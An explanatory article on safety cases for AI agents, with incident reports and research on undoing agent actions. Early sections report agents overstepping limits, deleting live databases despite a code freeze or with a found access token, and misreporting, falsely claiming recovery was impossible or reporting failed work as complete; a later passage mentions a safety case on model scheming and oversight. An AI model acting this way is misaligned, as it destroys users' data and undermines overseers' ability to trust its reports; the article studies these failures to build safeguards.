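# Safety cases for AI agents in high-impact workflows: showing before deployment that actions can be explained and undone

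## What is a safety case, and why would an AI agent need one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in these industries had long shown safety by following design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers assess their own systems thoroughly. Today the developer of a nuclear plant or an aircraft system writes a safety case before a major decision, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and proposes the same practice for the most capable AI systems.

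An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human involvement in between. For example, a chatbot might draft a refund email for a person to send, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and send the email itself. Each request the agent makes to a piece of software, such as reading a file or sending a payment, is a tool call. A high-impact workflow is a sequence of tasks in which a wrong action can seriously harm people, money, rights or essential services. Examples include paying invoices and updating patient records.

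Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. For example, once an agent has a password that lets it delete live customer data, a hazard exists, even if no harm ever follows.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based platform for writing and running software. Lemkin described in plain language what the app should do, and the agent wrote and ran the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent ran its destructive commands after some database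 queries came back empty.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted, in a message that LatestLY reproduced.

The rollback worked because Replit had already been saving the app's state. Two months earlier, Soto (2025) had described the mechanism in *Replit App History* on behalf of Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint captured the code and the database together, and Neon kept the history of changes, typically for up to seven days. Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible. Replit responded to the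 false message by making the agent search the company's documentation, which, as The Stack pointed out at the time, already described a rollback that reverted database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones. Until then, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, preview, testing and production had shared a single database. SaaStr ranked this as the biggest cause of the trouble and admitted that nobody there had realised it.

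The incident was small (Heise reports that the app was a demo), and The Stack notes that Lemkin never posted the full sequence of prompts. But the user and the company agree that the agent deleted the data without permission, that it gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered, and that a saved copy brought the data back.

### Explaining, reversing and rolling back

Lemkin's posts raise three easily confused questions: whether anyone can say what the agent did and why, whether the effect can be undone, and whether the undo works when somebody needs it. The answers differed in the Replit case, and a safety case has to answer each question separately.

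When pressed for a reason, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", a phrase that Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quoted from the screenshots. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the commands. Lemkin could check the agent's statement in the same exchange that the data was gone for good, which was false, but nobody outside could check the one about panic. A log of the commands, with the inputs before each one and the permissions in force, would be far better evidence of what happened, though it still might not show why. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem to establish what happened.

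Such a log also has to come from the systems the agent acts on. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case from the same month with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's own files. The user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and the move commands then destroyed the files one after another. The agent reported the stage complete, so a record built from its own messages would have shown a success.

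Whether an effect can be undone depends on the action and on what has happened since. Deleted rows can be restored if a copy exists. Vanlightly's example of an effect that cannot be undone is an email that the wrong person has read. Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company are harder to reverse. Engineers classify actions by whether they can be undone, but these classes do not measure harm. A charge that a company refunds a week later may already have left somebody unable to pay the rent.

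A rollback can fail even when the action is reversible in principle. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a start-up, through its cloud provider, Railway. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a request to delete the storage volume. According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, anyone who deleted a volume through its web dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once with no undo.

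Backups did not help PocketOS either. Its founder complained that they were on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the company rebuilding records by hand. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to program requests. Unlike the Replit customer, who had a working undo despite being told otherwise, PocketOS had no undo of its own and depended on what its provider could retrieve.

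### What a safety case adds to a test report

A test report gives results, which might show that the agent completed 94 of 100 trial tasks. The documentation that a developer publishes with a model describes the model as sold to all customers, including its test scores and known weaknesses. Both can serve as evidence, but neither includes the reasoning needed to justify a decision such as "this agent may issue refunds of up to $200 in this company's billing system".

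Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. They insist that a safety case must explain why its information is enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

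Applied to Lemkin's app, the objective might be that no action by the agent can permanently destroy customer records. One argument would be that the agent cannot reach the live database, with permission tests as evidence. Another would be that staff can restore any deletion within an hour, with timed restore drills as evidence. The scope would name the version of the agent, the database and the settings. Anyone who had tried to write down the first of these arguments in July 2025 would have had to check which database the agent was using, and would have found that there was only one. (A full case also records the reasons that connect evidence to each claim, and the specific doubts that could break it.)

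The argument in a safety case depends on the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a fictional firm, RobotCorp. The decision is whether to fund more work on the project, so the case only needs to show that someone could later argue the agent is safe to deploy, once the specified controls are in place and the evidence meets its targets. A manager could not rely on the same document to approve a launch.

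Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### Why ordinary testing leaves a gap

Traditional safety cases assume the system is predictable. Engineers build it to a specification, list the ways it can fail, and expect the same input to produce the same output. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these assumptions fail for AI, because developers discover what a model can do after training it. The company running an agent may also not control when the model changes, since an outside supplier can update it without notice.

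With agents, the trouble begins when they choose their own steps. Nobody told the agent in the Railway case to delete anything. By Abdelwahab's account, it decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Someone testing the agent on its assigned task would have had little reason to check whether it would delete a storage volume.

An agent may also act differently when it gets the same request twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times. For each task, it takes the share of runs that succeeded, subtracts the share that failed, and squares the difference. The agent's consistency score is the average of these squares over all tasks, from 0 to 1.

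An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half has the same 50% accuracy as one that succeeds half the time at every task. However, the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. An operator can keep the first agent off the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail at any task. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at every task scores only 0.64.

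Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks. It dates from February 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. Its overall reliability score leaves out safety violations because an average would hide them, a choice that matters for safety cases whatever the current scores are. An agent that does catastrophic damage in 1% of tasks and behaves well in the rest would look good on average, but at a thousand tasks a day it would do that damage ten times daily.

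Undoing an agent's action can also affect other people using the same systems. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of a file that an agent has edited. Restoring a saved copy reverses the edit but can erase what a colleague has written since. A trial in which the agent works alone would not reveal this problem.

More tests narrow these gaps but don't close them, so the argument for letting an agent act has to rest partly on things outside the model, such as what its credentials permit and which backup copies exist.

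### Why the argument has to come before deployment

Those things need to be in place before the mistake, because a company cannot save the state of a database after an agent has wiped it. Saved history also expires. With Neon's typical window of seven days, Replit's checkpoints probably could not have reversed a deletion that nobody noticed for two weeks.

The authority to restore data is easier to overlook. PocketOS owned its data, but only its provider, Railway, could restore it, and the start-up had to wait while Railway found out whether that was possible. A safety case written beforehand would have had to state who could perform the restore and how long it would take. Logging must also be set up beforehand, because the agent's later account of its actions cannot replace a log that nobody switched on.

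*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that modify themselves, calls for rollback to be a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to return to an earlier prompt. It also calls for developers to identify irreversible actions before enabling an update, and to put stricter controls on those actions. Vanlightly would also not let the agent do the repair itself, since whatever led it to misread the situation can also spoil its attempt to fix it.

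The argument also has to be kept up to date. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database, so changes made there do not directly modify live data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Restoring live data takes a separate procedure. A safety case written in July 2025 that relied on Lemkin's one-click recovery would now be out of date, because that button no longer restores the live database.

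## How is a safety case structured?

A safety case is structured as a tree, with one claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. This lets a reviewer see, when the case loses a support such as Replit's one-click recovery, which claim depended on it and which larger claim depended on that one.

### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim names the system, its use and its setting. Like every claim in the case, it must be either true or false. "The agent cannot issue a refund above $200" meets this requirement, but "the agent is robust" does not until someone defines "robust".

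The description of the setting needs to cover how people actually work, which can differ from the procedure manual. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug infusions in intensive care. The standard procedure is for nurses to have a written prescription before they start. But in an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, a nurse may give the drug first and get the prescription later. An AI system that could not proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but delay the treatment.

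Next the author lists the hazards and turns each one into requirements. Habli and colleagues at the University of York describe a satellite that uses a neural network to look for wildfires in its images and alerts a ground station. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires the satellite photographs. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that does not exist, which leaves fewer of them for real ones. To control that, the system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Each requirement then becomes a smaller claim that somebody can check by measurement.

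The author supports each of the smallest claims with evidence, such as a test result, an inspection or a log. The warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. People often leave the warrant out because it seems obvious.

An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, makes a good example. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer recalls having to write a safety case for a submission to the FDA, the US medical regulator, and wondering what it could add to the design documents, risk files and test reports the team already had. A fragment of such a case, with invented figures, might look like this:

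- **Top claim:** The pump is acceptably safe for giving prescribed drugs to adults in intensive care, when trained nurses use it with the maker's own tubing.
- **Hazard:** The patient receives much more of the drug than the doctor prescribed.
- **Claim 1:** The pump rejects any rate above the limit the hospital has set for that drug. *Evidence:* tests of every drug in the pump's library, at its limit and just above it.
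- **Claim 2:** The pump stops within two seconds if the measured flow exceeds the set rate by 10%. *Evidence:* bench tests with simulated motor faults.
- **Claim 3:** If the power fails, a valve closes and no drug runs into the patient under gravity. *Evidence:* 500 power cuts on production pumps.
- **Warrant:** An overdose can come only from a wrong setting, a fault that speeds up the pump, or free flow after a power failure. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis, reviewed by nurses and by engineers who did not design the pump.

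The engineer's team would already have had the evidence for the first three claims. Only the warrant is new, and it is false. If a nurse hangs a bag of the drug at ten times the expected strength, the patient gets a tenfold overdose even though the rate is within the limit, the flow is correct and the valve works. A specific doubt like this, which undermines a claim or the step that supports it, is called a defeater. The maker now has to add a fourth claim (perhaps that the pump reads a barcode on the bag) or narrow the top claim.

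### Two notations

Engineers usually draw these trees in one of two notations from the 1990s. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has few kinds of box, while Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more, including separate symbols for context and justifications.

| Part of the pump case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump is acceptably safe for..." | Claim | Goal |
| Dividing the hazard by its causes | Argument | Strategy |
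| The power-cut test report | Evidence | Solution |
| "An overdose can come only from..." | Side claim | Justification or assumption |
| Adults, intensive care, trained nurses | Description attached to the claim | Context |

GSN also lets an author mark a goal as undeveloped, meaning that it still needs support, or leave a blank in curly brackets for the name of the actual system. Black squares on a diagram lead to separate arguments about how much confidence a step deserves. Habli and colleagues put one where their argument depends on having found all the hazardous scenarios.

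The same argument can appear in either notation. Habli and colleagues used GSN to redraw another group's argument about general-purpose AI models. The main improvement was that they required definitions of terms such as "unacceptable outcomes".

### Assurance 2.0: stricter steps and a search for doubts

Neither notation guarantees that the smaller claims support the larger one. In some early safety cases, a line between two claims meant only that the author had divided the subject that way. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International propose a stricter method.

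They want every step to be deductive where possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. In an inductive step, the smaller claims only make the larger one more likely. The three claims about the pump form an inductive step by themselves. Adding the warrant that no other cause exists makes the step deductive, so a critic who disputes the conclusion must dispute one of the claims or the warrant. If authors cannot make a step deductive, they have to acknowledge the gap. While the design is still changing, they can insert an unsupported side claim as a reminder that something is missing.

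Bloomfield and Rushby allow five basic kinds of argument step. *Evidence incorporation* ties evidence to a claim, and *decomposition* splits a claim into parts. *Concretion* replaces a vague claim with a precise one, and *calculation* derives one value from others. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example moving from pumps on the test bench to pumps in hospitals. For AI agents, moving from a test environment to the live system is a substitution, and it needs a warrant that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

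#### Weighing evidence

Evidence for a claim is worth little if it would look the same were the claim false. One measure of its weight that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

(P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not *c*)) / (P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not *c*))

Suppose a sound backup procedure passes a restore drill 95% of the time and a faulty one 5% of the time. A pass then has a weight of (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the drill is so easy that both pass equally often, the weight is zero. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of low, medium or high to exact numbers.

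#### A defeater that breaks a claim

Their example is the claim that a test oracle, which decides whether a test's result is correct, is sound. The evidence is that engineers checked it extensively against the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then and learns that they have, "a little". The old checks would have come out the same whether or not the oracle can judge the new requirements, so their weight is zero and the claim is unsupported.

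This is an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason for believing a claim without showing that the claim is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe the opposite. The nurse's tenfold bag rebuts the pump's warrant because it is a fourth cause of overdose. A faulty oracle can easily undercut an agent's safety case too. If a company changes its refund policy but still marks the agent's test refunds against the old one, a perfect score is no evidence that the agent follows the new policy.

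#### A defeater that the author answers

Some nuclear safety cases use random tests to support a claim about how often a system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an analyst who offers a report that the system "passed N tests". A critic objects that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures along the way are ignored. The analyst then claims more precisely that the system met N successive demands without failure and that nobody observed any other failures. If the report supports this wording, the critic's objection (a "defeater") no longer applies.

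The new wording also lets the analyst calculate confidence in the claim. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 0.999 chance of succeeding on each one, so its chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. Someone who sees 3,000 successes in a row can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the demands are independent and resemble those in real use, and the analyst needs a further side claim to support both assumptions.

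#### Doubts that remain

An author cannot answer every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to search for them systematically, record what they find, and make a conscious decision about each doubt that remains. They suggest having another team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier task, because a countercase needs only one strong defeater.

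How much remaining doubt is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby leave practitioners to set the thresholds. The paper applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all new kinds of cyber attack within a day. For the exercise, it assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly the monitoring works, so the method lets the analyst set the doubt aside. A doubt about speed would not be minor for an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

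Confidence in a safety case's top claim can be much lower than confidence in the claims that support it. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. Twenty such claims at 99% each give 0.99^20, or about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposed methods for more elaborate calculations, all of which could produce implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their later view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

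### Component cases: when a supplier provides part of the system

Safety engineers use component cases for parts that a company buys from a supplier. For example, a motor's supplier cannot know whether the motor will end up in a pump or a garage door, so the supplier argues that it is safe under stated conditions. A pump maker that buys the motor then shows that those conditions hold and uses the supplier's claim in the larger safety case for the pump.

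The statement of conditions has a different name in each industry:

- Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, the supplier provides a safety manual.
- Under ISO 26262, for road vehicles, the supplier of a part developed without a particular car in mind lists its assumptions of use.
- Under EN 50129, for railway signalling, the supplier gives safety application conditions.

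If the motor's conditions included a maximum temperature, the pump's maker would have to show that the casing stays cooler than that.

Suppliers of AI models generally provide no such statement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows the consequences through RobotCorp, its fictional robot maker, whose coding agent runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share). The RobotCorp team tried to use that safety case as a component case and ran into three problems.

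DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where the company could make assumptions about its own oversight. Customers who buy the model don't get that oversight. The claim concerned "severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also had unresolved defeaters. The team withdrew an inherited warrant that treated oversight of agents as equivalent to oversight of human staff, because agents work faster and produce far more.

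A company in this position has no supported claim about how the model will behave, so its argument has to hold even if the model misbehaves, and its evidence has to come from the controls around the model. RobotCorp's team narrowed the model's use from the whole company to product development. They also widened the system under review to include the software development process and the robots, so they could add safeguards to both.

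The company also has to write the conditions that its supplier left out. RobotCorp's claim covers one configuration for three months. If the model changes from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent may not add code to the company's products until the team has revalidated it. A buyer can ask its supplier for known ways the model fails and for test results tied to an identified version. Without these, the buyer has to discover the failures itself.

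A small team spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp exercise, working on paper without building the safeguards. Their final list contained 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved. Two of those rated high are that an agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, and that safeguards that look independent may fail together. The case was too immature for the team to carry out the last stage of Assurance 2.0, which is to assess the remaining doubt.

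### Adapting the structure to AI

York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects arguments that AI researchers usually make separately. It has an ethical argument at the top, an argument about the whole system in its setting below that, and arguments about the models inside the system at the bottom, whether single-purpose or general-purpose.

The ethical argument covers who carries the risk, which a list of hazards can miss. Habli and colleagues require a claim that no group bears risk from the system without benefiting from it. A refund agent with a low overall error rate could still fail this test if its errors fell mainly on customers who gained nothing from faster refunds. The system argument has to cover what happens both within and outside the intended setting.

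The York group also traces hazards into a model's training. In one example, a system learns to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The developers gave the model information about the change from the previous dose and penalized large changes during training, and the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and it was measured on past cases, so it does not show how patients would have fared.

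A company that buys its model usually cannot retrain it in this way, so it has to control the hazard elsewhere in the system, for example with a monitor that blocks large changes or switches to a simpler program. Habli and colleagues warn that such monitors are harder to build for AI, because there is often no correct answer to compare the output with while the system is running.

Habli and colleagues do not follow any single system through all the levels of the argument. They call for case studies on real AI systems and note that safety arguments for general-purpose models have not yet had independent scrutiny.

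The 2026 framework by Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, is more of a kit. It sorts claims by what makes them true, which affects the evidence they need. The examples for a refund agent here are illustrative:

| Kind of claim | Example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The agent is acceptably safe for issuing refunds at this company | Smaller claims of the kinds below |
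| Marginal | The agent makes no more wrong refunds than the staff did | A comparison on the same cases, with a limit set in advance |
| Constrained | The agent is safe for domestic orders from the past 30 days | Evidence that the system enforces those boundaries |
| Limited by controls | The agent's credentials do not permit refunds above $200 | Inspection of the permissions |
| Limited by the model itself | The model refuses to refund an account with no matching order | Tests by people trying to make it fail |

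The difference between the last two rows matters most for agents. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as a property of the model only if it comes from the model itself. If a filter around the model blocks the request, the claim is about a control. A company can inspect its own filter, but a refusal that comes from a supplier's model may disappear when the supplier updates it.

The framework also classifies arguments by how they work. An author can argue that several safeguards together are enough, that the system is no worse than a baseline, that the estimated risk is below a threshold, that engineers have found and removed the cause of a past failure, that the system lacks the ability to do harm, or that it follows a recognised standard. Evidence can include tests, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, operating records and studies of the model's inner workings. Lee and colleagues combine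 these into four patterns for common problems. In the pattern for systems that keep changing, each update needs evidence that the change followed a controlled process, that safety results did not get worse, and that live measurements stay within limits set beforehand.

The framework responds to gaps that Lee and colleagues found in 112 earlier studies. Many of the studies compared a system with a baseline without saying how safe the baseline was, and at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates therefore require authors to state their comparators, their thresholds and the changes that trigger a new review.

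Lee and colleagues tried the templates on a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. Since tenders have no objectively correct score, they measured consistency. On 200 synthetic cases, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that the AI process could be safely adopted.

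The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On 200 cases, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The study compared its 5% limit with the 2.8% rate, but the marginal claim is about the difference between the two processes. GPT-4o only scored documents and did not send payments or change records, so the pilot did not test the templates on a system whose mistakes somebody would have to undo.

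## Which agent actions can be undone?

Automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, has an exact definition of a reversible action. Planners describe a state as the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action can be taken only when certain facts are true, and it makes some facts true and others false. It is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before the action.

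*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action *a* as reversible over a set of states S if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every state *s* in S where *a* is possible, taking *a* and then π leads back to *s*. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on S. Suppose an agent sets the priority of a support ticket to high. If every ticket was normal before, setting the priority back to normal undoes the change. If some tickets were low, no single sequence works for all of them, and an agent that did not record the old priority cannot tell which sequence to use.

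### Why the planning definition is too weak

The definition requires only that a way back exists, even if it is expensive or may fail. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses the example of an agent that shops online, where every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. The agent can remove an item from the cart at a cost of 1. If the item sells out before it reaches the cart, one new search, also at a cost of 1, puts the agent back where it started.

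To undo placing an order and get back to a full cart, the agent has to cancel the order, search for the item and add it again, at a cost of 3. If the item has already shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total cost is 12. These costs apply only if the item is still in stock. Each time it has sold out, the agent has to search and try again, and nothing limits how often this can happen. The planning definition still counts the order as reversible, on the assumption that one of the attempts eventually succeeds.

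Canonaco and colleagues set a budget for recovery and count an action as safely reversible only if the worst case stays within it. A best case within the budget shows only that such a recovery is possible. They suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action whose worst case has no acceptable limit.

Planning models also contain only the facts that somebody wrote into them, so they can miss some of an action's effects. For example, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one computer does not withdraw a software release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The definition also does not specify who must be able to take the further actions, and in the PocketOS case only the provider could.

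### Three conditions for exact restoration

Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore propose a stricter test in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026. The party that acted can restore the earlier state exactly only if three conditions hold:

- **Record:** A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole of the earlier state.
- **Authority:** The party that acted can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
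- **No outside exposure:** No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might contain every old value and so meet the condition about records. But it would not give the agent permission to restore those values, and it would not help a customer who had already read the wrong figure.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. Several of their examples involve Git, which most programmers use to keep the history of their files as a series of saved steps called commits.

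| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the changes that are waiting for a Git commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again, though a trace may remain | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
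| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Sending a message to people outside the company | Never act alone |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords, service availability and physical objects. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and any call the system does not recognise counts as R4.

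The classes describe calls that succeed as requested, so they don't cover malfunctions. A safety case would need a separate argument for failures like the one in the Gemini CLI case.

By convention, a message meant for outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it, but a change to a record that incidentally sends a notification is classed only by how recoverable the change is. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every possible notification might choose a higher class.

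### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to software. Each tool does something such as reading a calendar or editing a file. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of the tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 (57%) irreversible. They used AI to help draft the labels, which they treat as draft judgements.

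An agent may have many tools that take irreversible actions but rarely use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% (about 8,000) of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's customers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in one task. The irreversible share would probably be much higher for an agent that pays invoices.

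#### Comparing the labels with the tools' own hints

MCP tools can carry four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, the default is the riskier answer. But a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that a server can describe a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, so software should not rely on hints from untrusted servers.

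Waghmare and Sufi assumed the hints were accurate and converted them into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They found usable hints for 481 of the tools, and the resulting class differed from their own label for 118 of these (24.5%). The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. No combination of hints produces "compensable", so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were mismatches.

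For 61 tools, the hints and the registry (the list of draft labels) differ in a way that would change whether the agent has to ask permission. If the registry is right, an agent following the hints would ask unnecessarily for 41 of these tools and fail to ask when it should for the other 20. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but are listed as irreversible in the registry. The two sources are therefore not interchangeable as evidence in a safety case, though this comparison cannot establish which is right.

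#### Reviewing the labels

Waghmare and Sufi then checked a sample of 150 tools, including every tool they had labelled restorable or compensable. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated the first nine tools one at a time, in one case following an AI's recommendation, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the rest. He left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

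The review is weak evidence about the labels' accuracy, because one AI-assisted author cannot independently check his own project. The pattern of disagreement is more useful. The review agreed with 30 of the 34 "irreversible" labels and 28 of the 34 "no effect" labels, but with only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. It relabelled 15 of the other 30 tools as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who can carry out the recovery, which are two of their own three conditions.

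"Restorable" is also the highest class at which an agent may act without asking, so a company that used the registry's R1 labels would be depending on the least reliable ones.

### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery experiments on files, Git, databases and browsers. They used invented data on local machines and picked cases to test particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery works in general, but a single failure can still disprove a claim that it always works.

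#### Files

In the file experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some runs a simulated colleague then edited it too. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The simplest restored the whole file from the saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's change. The researchers tested each method with and without the colleague's edit, on four versions of the file.

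| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

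Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's later edit in all eight trials that included one. A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have counted all eight as successes. The cautious methods never lost the colleague's work, but when they left the file unchanged, the agent's mistake stayed in it for a person to fix.

In other trials, the system could not save a copy before the edit, so it treated the edit as R4 and withheld it. The edits in these experiments came one after another, so the experiments do not show what happens if a colleague is typing while the rollback runs.

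#### Git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi ran six real MCP tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, through 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text. A complete repeat gave identical results.

Git's commit tool had been labelled restorable because a command called a soft reset takes back the latest commit and leaves the files as they are. This worked for ordinary commits. But when a programmer is halfway through combining two lines of work, Git keeps markers that record the pending merge. If the agent commits at that point, a soft reset brings back the files but not the markers. The published undo instructions therefore need an exception for pending merges.

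The soft reset also went wrong if another contributor had committed after the agent. It removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented this by stopping the reset if it was not.

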